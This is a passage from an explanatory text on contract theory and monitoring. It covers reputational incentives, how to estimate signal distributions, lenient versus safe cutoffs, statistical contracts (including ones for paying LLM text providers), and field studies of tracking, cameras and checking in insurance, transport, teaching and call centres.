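Some agents have to use their own judgement as well as choose how hard to work, and they may care more about their reputation than about this year's pay. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, drops the assumption that pay can depend on everything the principal observes. His agent is an expert who wants the principal to think he is capable. The principal can see the consequence of the agent's decision, and may also see the decision itself.

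In Prat's example, half of all experts are good, and the right decision is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A bad expert's private signal is a coin toss. A good expert's signal is always correct when the right decision is 1, but is a coin toss when the right decision is 0. An expert doesn't know which type he is. A signal of 1 raises the chance that he is good to 3/5, and a signal of 0 lowers it to 1/3.

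Suppose the principal sees the agent's decision and expects him to follow his signal. The table shows how likely she then thinks he is to be good.

| Expert's decision | Right decision was 1 | Right decision was 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Chose 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Choosing 1 never makes the expert look worse than choosing 0 and sometimes makes him look better, so he would choose 1 even when his signal is 0. He therefore can't be following his signal in equilibrium. In the simplest equilibria, he makes the same decision whatever his signal is, so he is right half the time and the principal learns nothing about his ability.

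If the principal sees only whether the agent was right, she thinks he is good with probability 3/5 after a success and 2/5 after a failure. He then does best by being right as often as possible, so he follows his signal and is right 5/8 of the time. Hiding his decision improves both his choices and the principal's knowledge of his ability. Prat suggests this may help explain why investors see only occasional snapshots of what their fund managers hold.

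The example depends on ability being more useful for recognising one situation than the other. It also depends on there being no performance pay, because a large enough bonus for being right would make the expert follow his signal even if the principal could see his decision.

In Prat's model, the principal always benefits from seeing consequences, but this result depends on the two kinds of mistake being equally bad. In *Costly transparency*, Fox and Van Weelden show that seeing consequences can hurt the principal when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose an inspector thinks a bridge is 90% likely to be safe. If he wants to be proved right, he will open it, even if a collapse would be a hundred times as bad as a needless closure.

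Legal penalties can similarly discourage people from using their judgement. *The wrong kind of information* (Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider, 2023) studies agents who decide whether to undertake risky projects, using some information that a court could later verify and some that it couldn't. If a project causes harm, the court uses the verifiable information to judge how likely it is that the agent was biased towards going ahead. Punishment deters bad projects, but it also makes unbiased agents reluctant to act on good information they couldn't prove they had. In this model, better unverifiable information always raises efficiency, but better verifiable information may not.

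## Estimating the signal distributions and allowing for error

A principal who has paid for data still has to know how the signals are distributed when the agent works and when he doesn't. Contract theory usually assumes that she knows both distributions exactly. In practice she has to estimate them, and Dütting and colleagues warn that small errors can undermine an optimal contract.

### What to estimate, and from which data

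To write a pass-fail contract, the principal needs the signal distribution under the target action and under each deviation that costs the agent less. She also needs an upper limit on what each deviation saves him.

Trials with known effort are the most direct way to estimate the signal distributions. A factory can ask supervised staff to assemble some widgets carefully and others carelessly, and then scan them all. But people told to be careless may not behave like real shirkers. Audits avoid this problem because the factory watches a random sample of workers and compares the scans of their widgets with what they actually did.

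Records from past contracts are the cheapest source, but they show signals without the actions that produced them, and they cover only the actions that agents chose. If the old contract worked, every agent took the target action. Ten years of records would then give an excellent estimate of the signal distribution under the target action but no information about the distribution under the deviation, which determines the lenient cutoff. Records from a time when the firm paid a flat wage may help because those agents had a reason to shirk, though some of them may have worked anyway.

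Georgiadis and Powell (2022), in *A/B Contracts*, make a similar point about a firm that pays teenagers a piece rate α for each knife set they sell. If the firm's margin is m and average sales are a, a small rise in the piece rate changes its profit by

(m − α) × (the resulting rise in sales) − a

per unit. The firm knows everything here except how sales respond, and no amount of data collected at a single piece rate will reveal that.

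The firm can run a randomised test in which it changes the pay of half its workers and measures how much more they sell and which sales levels become more likely. A small rise in incentives produces the same extra effort whichever change in pay causes it. So if the firm also knows the workers' utility of money, one test lets it predict the effect of any other small change in pay, including a switch towards bonuses.

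Georgiadis and Powell checked this on data from an experiment by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, in which people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes under various pay schemes. Average output differed by 6.4% between schemes. When Georgiadis and Powell used data from two piece-rate schemes to predict output under the other piece rates, the average error was 0.7%. The error was 2.3% when they used piece rates to predict output under bonuses, or the reverse. In a model fitted to the same data, a firm that ran one test would get about 68% of the profit gain available to a firm that knew everything.

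To predict the effects of large changes in pay, Georgiadis and Powell assume that each output level's probability is linear in effort and that effort responds to incentives with a constant elasticity. A principal who wants a lenient cutoff would rely heavily on the first assumption, because she needs to know the distribution of output when the agent shirks, and perhaps nobody in either half of the test came close to shirking.

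Rare signals are also hard to estimate. In the scanning example, the high KL divergence of 3.2 depends on a careful worker getting a bad scan 1% of the time. A trial of 100 careful scans has a 37% chance of containing no bad ones, which would make the estimated probability zero and the estimated KL divergence infinite. After such a trial, a principal who wants 95% confidence can rule out only probabilities above about 3%. If the true probability is 2%, the KL divergence is only 2.6, and a careful worker is about four times as likely to get two bad scans out of three as when the probability is 1%.

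### How a lenient cutoff fails

Suppose the agent with effort cost 0.8 produces normal signals with variance 1, and their mean is 1 if he works. In the principal's trials, staff who made no effort produced signals with mean 0, so she sets a lenient cutoff of 0.1 for the average signal. But real shirkers do a little tidying up, which takes almost no effort and raises the mean to 0.2.

| Signals | Shirker passes at 0.1, as she expects | Shirker passes at 0.1, in fact | Utility he loses by shirking | Shirker passes at 0.5, in fact |
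|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31% | 69% | 0.36 | 6.7% |
| 100 | 16% | 84% | 0.15 | 0.13% |
| 400 | 2.3% | 98% | 0.02 | one in a billion |

The agent saves 0.8 by shirking and loses much less than that in expected pay, so he shirks at all three sample sizes. More data make the contract worse because the average signal gets closer to 0.2, which is above the cutoff, while the principal narrows the gap between the two wages, thinking her test is improving. She can't fix this by widening the gap again, since with 25 signals it would have to be 2.6 in utility, which would put the low wage below the floor of −6.9.

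A cutoff of 0.5 still works despite the estimation error, but the principal also has to allow for the error when she sets the wages. If she chooses a wage gap that leaves an agent with a shirking mean of 0 exactly indifferent between working and shirking, he will shirk if she has underestimated that mean at all. To prevent this, she has to widen the gap by about 7% with 25 signals and by about 0.1% with 100.

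The safer cutoff needs about three times as many signals for the same protection against false negatives. With 25 signals, its agency cost is about 0.17, compared with the 0.0001 she had expected from the lenient cutoff. With 100 signals, its agency cost is below 0.00001, so she has little reason to risk using the lenient one.

### Choosing the margin

Suppose the principal is confident that the shirking mean is at most u. A cutoff just above u then works for every mean she considers possible, and false negatives fall at a rate of nearly (1 − u)²/2. For other kinds of signal, she can list the distributions that the deviation might plausibly produce. The best rate she can count on is the smallest KL divergence from any of them to the target.

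Trial signals from shirkers narrow the list. With k of them, the estimated mean has a standard error of 1/√k, so a cautious choice of u is the estimate plus 2/√k. If the estimate is 0, then 100 trial signals give u = 0.2 and a rate of 0.32, and 2,500 give u = 0.04 and a rate of 0.46. The larger trial reduces the number of signals she needs under every later contract by about 30%. Even the larger trial doesn't protect her if trial shirkers behave differently from real ones. To guard against that, she needs audits or a wider margin.

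*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) studies a principal who knows only the average signal at each effort level and judges a contract by its worst case. Zuo proves that linear pay is optimal, even with several tasks, when both parties are risk-neutral and pay can't be negative. For one task, the proof compares any pay schedule over a range of outputs with the straight line between its endpoints. If output always lands on one endpoint or the other, the schedule and the line pay the same on average. Average pay along the line depends only on average output, so the line does equally well under every other distribution with the same average, while the original schedule may do worse.

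That worst case is too pessimistic for a principal with many independent signals, because the distribution of their average can't be concentrated at two extremes. Suppose she knows only that each signal lies between 0 and 1 and that its mean is 0.7 after work and 0.3 after shirking. By Hoeffding's inequality, a cutoff of 0.5 for the average of n signals keeps the chance of either error below exp(−0.08n), which is 0.03% with 100 signals. The chance of error therefore falls exponentially with the number of signals even if she doesn't know the shape of either distribution, though not at the best possible rate.

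### Contracts as hypothesis tests

Some work in computer science treats the contract as a statistical test from the start. *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies a client who pays a provider to train a classifier, such as one that helps a hospital decide which patients to admit. The provider secretly chooses how much training data to buy. The client sees only how many held-out examples the classifier gets right, and wants to minimize the most she might have to pay.

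With two possible dataset sizes, the best contract pays a fixed sum for every result that is more likely with the larger dataset and nothing otherwise. The sum is

(difference in cost) / (total variation distance),

where the total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. This is also the test with the smallest sum of false positives and false negatives. For the normal signals above, believed to have means 0 and 1, it gives a cutoff of 0.5. A client who cares about the largest payment has no reason to be lenient, and so she gets a safety margin without asking for one.

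Saig and colleagues then let the client estimate the distributions. She trains classifiers on small samples from a pilot dataset, fits a curve to their accuracy, and extrapolates to larger datasets. On real learning curves, the classifier she received got gradually worse the more she underestimated accuracy, but its accuracy collapsed if she overestimated even slightly. The provider then couldn't expect to reach the bar, so it bought the smallest dataset available.

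A low bar does less harm here than in the previous example because the provider can choose among many dataset sizes. A low bar reduces its effort only slightly, whereas the agent with two actions drops straight to shirking. A bar that is too high fails in both settings, so the cutoff needs a margin on both sides. If work raised the mean signal only to 0.4 instead of 1, a cutoff of 0.5 would fail most agents who worked, and more signals would again make things worse.

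*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) applies the idea to companies that sell text written by large language models. Customers usually pay per token (a word or part of a word), so a provider can raise its profit by secretly answering with a cheaper model. Under the proposed contract, each answer is scored automatically and the customer pays according to the score.

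In this setting, the customer knows how each model's scores are distributed but not what the models cost to run, except that the best model costs at most b more than the cheapest. The lowest average payment that guarantees her the best model is b/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the chance that a cheaper model passes the test divided by the chance that the best model passes. This ratio is calculated for the cheaper model that is hardest to rule out and the best available test. With two models and a known cost difference, the formula matches the earlier one for a risk-neutral agent's pay.

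Saig and colleagues calculated contracts for three sizes of Llama 2 and CodeLlama, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and took the largest as the target. They estimated running costs from energy use.

- On two sets of programming problems, not knowing the costs raised the required payment by 14.9% and 14.7%. The easier set needed the higher payment, because the three models' pass rates were closer together.
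- On conversations that GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10, the lowest average payment rose from $4.19 to $4.82 per million tokens, or 15%. The contract with the smallest maximum payment paid nothing for the lowest quality, a base rate for most answers and extra for the best.

These results were calculated from benchmark scores, and no provider worked under the contracts. Saig and colleagues acknowledge that real prompts are much more varied than the benchmarks. The dollar amounts are obsolete because the models date from 2023 and early 2024 and are now far behind the best. The method still applies, but a customer would have to estimate the distributions again whenever a provider gained a new cheap model. In their 2026 survey, Dütting and colleagues report that providers still usually charge per token or by subscription, and that research on contracts for AI agents is only beginning.

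In their 2026 work on control systems, Jeong, Aswani and colleagues assume that the principal knows how the system behaves, and derive the exact distribution of the log-likelihood ratio under high and low effort. Finding the best two-wage contract then takes two nested one-dimensional searches, over the cutoff and the length of observation. In their wellness example, an insurer weighs a customer every week to tell whether she walks 110 or 70 steps a day per kilogram of body weight. The best contract lasts 80 weeks and pays $217 if she passes.

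Longer observation makes the test more accurate but delays the payment, and the customer is less patient than the insurer. With their discount factors and square-root utility, each extra week raises the insurer's cost by about 0.8%, or 90% over 80 weeks. The power-grid example uses the same discount factors for steps of a tenth of a second, which makes the generator implausibly impatient, so the optimal observation time of 1.8 seconds is not very informative. The wellness contract also relies on a standard formula for energy use. If a customer's metabolism differs from what the formula predicts, her expected weight shifts and the cutoff is misplaced, as in the example with normal signals.

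### How many samples a good contract takes

The number of samples a principal needs depends mostly on what each sample contains. In *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts*, Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2025) suppose that each sample gives the cost and signal distribution of every action available to one agent, and that the principal doesn't know how common each type of agent is. If there are m possible outcomes and payments lie between 0 and 1, she needs about (m + ln(1/δ))/ε² samples, apart from logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the best contract with probability 1 − δ. If payments have no upper limit, no finite number of samples is enough.

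*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts* (Høgsgaard, 2026) removes the remaining logarithmic factor for linear contracts. The number of agents needed is of order ln(1/δ)/ε², the same order as for evaluating a single contract, however many actions and outcomes there are. But the proven constant, which Høgsgaard did not try to reduce, is far too large to use. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about three million agents, while Hoeffding's inequality requires only about 185 to evaluate one contract.

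Learning is much harder if the principal sees only outcomes and has to experiment with pay. A tiny change in a payment can make the agent switch actions and abruptly change her profit. *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* (2022) showed that the number of rounds she needs can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. In *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026) found that her worst-case total shortfall from the best contract over T rounds is of order T^(m/(m+1)), up to logarithmic factors.

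A rough count explains the exponent. Only differences between payments affect the agent's choice, so the principal has m − 1 numbers to find. Searching them in steps of ε means trying about (1/ε)^(m−1) contracts, and it takes about 1/ε² rounds to tell whether one contract is better than another by ε, which gives a total of about (1/ε)^(m+1) rounds. Finer grades of outcome let the principal write better contracts, but the best one takes longer to find. For ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the search takes 1,000 rounds with two outcomes, a million with five and 100 billion with ten.

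The worst case involves a huge number of actions and no pattern in how they affect outcomes. If the number of actions is small and fixed, the method in *Learning Optimal Contracts* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) needs a number of rounds that is only polynomial in the number of outcomes. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) lists other assumptions that help, such as regular links between costs and outcomes. If the search is restricted to linear contracts, the total shortfall against the best linear contract is of order T^(2/3) for any number of outcomes, because setting the agent's share slightly too high costs the principal only slightly more.

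With rich data, the principal can avoid most of the problem by estimating the distribution of a single signal. Twenty checks of a widget can produce 21 different totals, and under the worst-case formula the principal would need 10²² rounds of experiments with pay. But if the checks are independent, their joint distribution depends only on the pass rate at each effort level. With three effort levels, 1,200 trial checks (400 per level) are enough to estimate every pass rate to within about five percentage points.

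## Field evidence on monitoring and incentive pay

Field studies measure how behaviour, costs and profits change when a principal gets better data. Nobody can measure the agency cost directly, because a firm's accounts show what it paid its workers but not what it would have paid if it had seen how hard they worked.

### Driving monitors in US car insurance

A car insurer is a principal that can't see how carefully its customers drive. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studies a large US insurer that offered new customers a tracking device. The data cover more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. The device stays plugged into the car for up to six months and records mileage, night driving, speeding and hard braking. Drivers who agree get an average of 4.6% off their first premium, and their score later determines a discount or surcharge. Only 10% to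 20% of new customers complete the programme.

In their first six months, these drivers averaged 0.014 fewer liability claims than other drivers with the same observable characteristics. Part of this gap could arise because safer drivers are more willing to be tracked. To isolate the change in driving, Jin and Vasserman compared each tracked driver's claims during monitoring with their claims in the following year, after the device was removed, and subtracted the change among untracked drivers over the same period.

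Tracked drivers filed 0.009 fewer claims while the device was in the car, a reduction of 23%. This change in driving accounts for 64% of the original gap of 0.014 claims, and the selection of safer drivers accounts for the rest. Drivers used the device for only 142 days on average, and Jin and Vasserman estimate that a full six months would have cut claims by 29.5%. After monitoring ended, claims in the two groups moved in parallel, which supports the comparison.

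The estimate applies to volunteers, who may find it easier than other people to drive more carefully. The insurer also based their reward on how safely they seemed likely to drive in future, rather than on careful driving itself. Jin and Vasserman can't separate the effect of the discount from the effect of drivers knowing they are monitored.

The results also show that an insurer learns little from claims alone. They imply about 0.030 claims per half-year with the device and 0.039 without it. If the insurer sees only whether a driver files a claim, the chi-squared divergence between these two ways of driving is about 0.003 per half-year. The insurer would need about 375 years of one driver's claims to match a single verdict on how the driver drove that is right 90% of the time.

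The tracking score is much more informative, though still noisy. Drivers who scored one standard deviation worse than average filed 29% more claims in the six months after monitoring. But Jin and Vasserman estimate that drivers are only moderately risk-averse, so the noise in the score hardly affects how many join.

The larger obstacle is drivers' dislike of being tracked. The average driver behaves as if monitoring costs $93, which includes the loss of privacy, the effort of driving more carefully and the trouble of deciding whether to opt in. The standard model includes the effort but not the loss of privacy. Overall, Jin and Vasserman estimate that the programme creates a surplus of $13.30 per driver per year, or 1.7% of premiums, and that nearly two-thirds of this comes from safer driving.

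### Tracking devices in minibuses

In Nairobi, a minibus driver typically pays the owner a fixed sum each day and keeps the remaining fares. This is close to selling him the business, so he has a strong reason to collect fares. But the owner pays for repairs, so the driver has too little reason to look after the vehicle.

For *Monitoring in Small Firms*, Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024) fitted 255 minibuses with devices that recorded location, daily productivity and safety (Kelley et al., 2019). They gave a randomly chosen group of owners access to the data through a mobile app. The other owners' minibuses had the same devices, so the comparison isolates the effect of letting owners see the data.

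Owners with access to the monitoring data changed the contract. They asked drivers for a smaller daily payment in exchange for more effort and less risk-taking, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Monitoring in Target Contracts* (2020). Drivers worked longer hours and did less of the risky driving that leads to repairs. The owners' costs fell and their profits rose, and Kelley and colleagues found suggestive evidence that some businesses expanded.

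This study comes closest of the group to the theory's account of a principal who gets better data, because the owners chose the new terms themselves. The smaller daily payment also fits the participation constraint, since a driver who has to work harder and take fewer risks needs something in return. Better data made careful driving cheaper to obtain, and the owners then asked for more of it. The rise in profits therefore combines the saving on the old target action with the gain from moving to a new one, so it doesn't measure the agency cost.

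A more recent trial can separate measurement from incentives. Adego, Demeke and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot with 50 minibus drivers in Addis Ababa, who also pay the owner a fixed daily fee. A device in every vehicle records an alert whenever the driver exceeds 70 km/h or brakes suddenly, and the driver's weekly score is the number of alerts. They randomly assigned drivers to a financial incentive, a non-financial incentive or a control group. Because every vehicle had a device, any difference between the groups must come from how the researchers used the data. However, with about 17 drivers per group, the pilot can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so it is mainly useful for planning a larger trial.

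### Cameras and attendance pay for teachers

A camera that records whether a teacher came to school comes close to measuring the teacher's action directly. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) tested such cameras in rural India. According to the research centre J-PAL, the sample was 113 informal education centres in Udaipur district.

In the camera schools, a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. A day counted only if the photographs were at least five hours apart and showed enough pupils, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation. Teachers in the comparison schools earned 1,000 rupees (about $22) a month for 21 days of teaching. Those in the camera schools earned 500 rupees for up to ten valid days and 50 rupees for each further day, so their monthly pay ranged from 500 to 1,300 rupees.

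Teacher absence was 21 percentage points lower in the camera schools than in the comparison schools, and pupils' test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher. The cameras measured only attendance, so teachers could have turned up and taught less. Since scores were still higher, any drop in teaching was too small to cancel the benefit of better attendance.

The extra attendance probably cost little. A teacher with 21 valid days earned 1,050 rupees, only 5% more than the flat wage. Teachers who came to school could also be fairly sure that the day would count, so noisy measurement added little risk to their pay.

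Pay rose with attendance only above a monthly threshold, which created a familiar problem in contracts that cover many separate choices. A teacher with three valid days and only six school days left in the month can't get past the threshold, so turning up earns nothing more. Duflo and colleagues accounted for this with a dynamic model of attendance, in which teachers responded strongly to the money. They also used the model to calculate which pay schedules would achieve attendance at the lowest cost.

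The trial changed monitoring and pay together, so it doesn't show what either would have done alone. Cameras might have achieved little without the new pay, and the new pay required some record of attendance.

### Varying the rate of checking

Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, changed the rate of checking in call centres without changing the pay formula. The callers asked people for donations and earned more for each pledge they recorded, so they could gain by recording false pledges. The company checked for this by phoning some of the supposed donors.

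If the company checks a fraction m of pledges, a caller who cares only about money gains from a false pledge unless the penalty is at least (1 − m)/m times the bonus. The penalty must be at least three times the bonus if the company checks a quarter of the pledges, and nine times if it checks a tenth.

Many callers behaved as this calculation predicts and cheated more when checks became rarer. But a substantial proportion didn't respond to the checking rate at all. Callers who felt the company treated them unfairly were more likely to take advantage of the rarer checks.

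The same monitoring system can therefore be worth a lot with one worker and almost nothing with another. A firm that writes one contract for everyone has to deter the workers who would cheat, so it may pay for checks on many who would be honest anyway. It also can't assume that the honest workers would stay honest if it treated them worse to save money.

The form of pay affects cheating too. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* reports an experiment with more than 80 workers and 6,500 donor calls. Paying workers according to their performance relative to their colleagues raised productivity compared with a fixed wage, but also led to considerable cheating and sabotage. A firm that judges such a contract only by measured results may underestimate the cost of workers sabotaging each other.

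### When monitoring backfires

*Money or Monitoring* (2025) tests extra monitoring at an electric-car manufacturer in China. Plant staff already visited each workstation about 11 times a week. For six weeks, monitors made an extra weekly visit to randomly chosen stations and filled in a form rating each worker. The experiment covered 79 stations, with 116 workers at the stations assigned extra visits and 200 at the others.

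Monitoring raised new workers' evaluation scores by 3.1 points, against an average of 81.3 in the comparison group. It did not change their hours, but it made them about 12% less likely to still be at the firm at the end of the year. By the study's calculations, the extra monitoring cost more than it was worth, mainly because the firm had to recruit and train replacements.

Pay can explain little of the improvement, because new workers earned an hourly wage and performance bonuses made up less than 1% of their pay. The researchers suggest that the monitors' specific guidance helped people do better work. Fear of dismissal could also have contributed. Team managers gave the scores and may have judged workers differently because of the extra visits, so actual quality could have improved less than the scores did.

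The rise in departures is easier to reconcile with the theory. If workers dislike being watched, a firm that monitors them more has to pay them more to keep them, and this firm increased monitoring without raising wages. In the same study, a one-time bonus of 1,600 yuan, about 47% of a month's pay, made workers more likely to stay and work longer hours, but it did not raise their evaluation scores. There was no significant interaction between the bonus and the monitoring, so there is no evidence that adding a bonus lets a firm get the benefits of close monitoring without the departures.

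Workers may also respond to monitoring by neglecting whatever the principal doesn't check. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and checked the quality of their work. Monitoring improved quality only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh, but it made punctuality substantially worse whatever the penalties were. Theft didn't change, and 10% of the students stole coins overall. A principal who looked only at quality would have judged monitoring with harsh penalties a success.

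These harms arise because the agent dislikes the monitoring itself or reacts to it in ways that the principal's data don't capture. They differ from the harms in the models where extra information weakens the principal's commitment.

But monitoring doesn't always have such effects. Gosnell, List and Metcalfe, in *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity*, compared monitoring, feedback, targets and pro-social incentives in an eight-month experiment with airline captains, and found monitoring and targets particularly effective at improving productivity. In the Indian trial, learning rose along with attendance. *Money or Monitoring* reviews other experiments with mixed results and argues that the value of more oversight depends on how much there already is. The Chinese workers already had 11 visits a week, whereas the Kenyan owners had previously known little about how their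 vehicles were driven.

A principal should probably treat monitoring as a change in the job, and measure how many workers leave and what happens to unmonitored work before she extends the monitoring. If she looks only at the measure she rewards, she will tend to overestimate its benefit.

### Do firms use lenient cutoffs?

The main evidence on bonus cutoffs is still the Joseph and Kalwani survey, in which firms most often reported paying the bonus to at least 75% of workers, the top category. Frick and colleagues also cite the survey's finding that firms tend to reward "acceptable" rather than "exceptional" performance. But both findings are consistent with much stricter cutoffs as well as lenient ones.

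For the agent with sixteen normal signals, the table shows who would pass under three cutoffs for the average signal. The expected average is 0 if he shirks and 1 if he works.

| Cutoff | Working agents who pass | Shirking agents who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.997% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 0.07% |

If everyone works, all three cutoffs put the firm in the survey's top category. To tell whether a cutoff is lenient in the theorem's sense, a researcher would need to know how many shirkers would pass, which a survey of bonus payments can't measure.

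Firms also have other reasons to pay most people a bonus, none of which requires rich data. Managers may want to avoid arguments with staff, or workers may have come to regard the bonus as part of their salary. A sales quota that most people can reach may motivate them as a goal or allow for differences between sales territories.

Later figures give less support to the idea of leniency. In *Measuring the Impact of Salesperson Input on Sales Compensation Program Effectiveness*, a survey hosted by a software vendor, firms reported that on average 55% of salespeople with a target for incentive pay had reached it the previous year. A pass-fail contract with that pass rate would be very expensive if everyone worked. It would be impossible for the agent with effort cost 0.8, because a pass would have to give him utility of at least 1.45 and his utility is always below 1.

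But a salesperson who falls slightly short of a pay target may still earn most of the incentive pay. In the same survey, 86% of firms set target pay for an expected level of performance. If everyone works and results are spread evenly around that level, about half of the salespeople will fall short.

Sales jobs are also a poor test of the theorem's predictions. WorldatWork's *2022 Sales Compensation Programs & Practices* (2022) found that 71% of organisations used two or three performance measures in their sales plans, and revenue was the most common. A year's revenue may come from hundreds of customers, but the salesperson decides how hard to work on each one. This is closer to the case where every choice produces its own signal, in which linear pay can be optimal, than to many scans of one widget. The survey evidence is therefore compatible with lenient cutoffs but gives little reason to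 think firms chose them for the theorem's reasons.

### Testing the convergence results

The field studies test the theory's claims about behaviour. The insurance, teaching and call-centre studies test whether agents respond when their payoffs depend on informative signals, and many agents do. The Kenyan trial tests whether principals rewrite contracts when their information improves. None of the studies varies the number of signals about a single action and measures the lowest pay that still induces it. They therefore provide no evidence on whether the agency cost falls exponentially, whether KL divergence ranks monitoring systems correctly, or whether a lenient cutoff is cheaper than a strict one.

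The exponential rate would be hard to detect even in an experiment designed to measure it. For the agent with effort cost 0.8, increasing the number of signals from ten to sixteen reduces the agency cost of the pass-fail contract with cutoff 0 from 0.3% to 0.01% of the first-best wage. Ordinary variation in pay and hiring would hide a difference that small.

A comparison with linear pay is more promising. With ten signals, employing this agent costs about 7% less under the pass-fail contract than under the linear one. If an employer offered some applicants the pass-fail contract and others the linear one, with the same average pay for those who work, applicants should accept the pass-fail contract about as readily as a linear contract that paid 7% more.

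The Chinese experiment gives a rough idea of the sample this would need. A signing bonus that raised pay by 16% over three months increased the acceptance rate for job offers by 10.6 percentage points, from 68%. If the effect is proportional, a 7% advantage would increase the rate by nearly 5 points. To detect that reliably, an employer would need about 1,500 applicants for each contract, whereas the Chinese experiment had 328 in total. The applicants would also have to understand both contracts well enough to judge their risk, which may be harder to achieve than recruiting enough of them.
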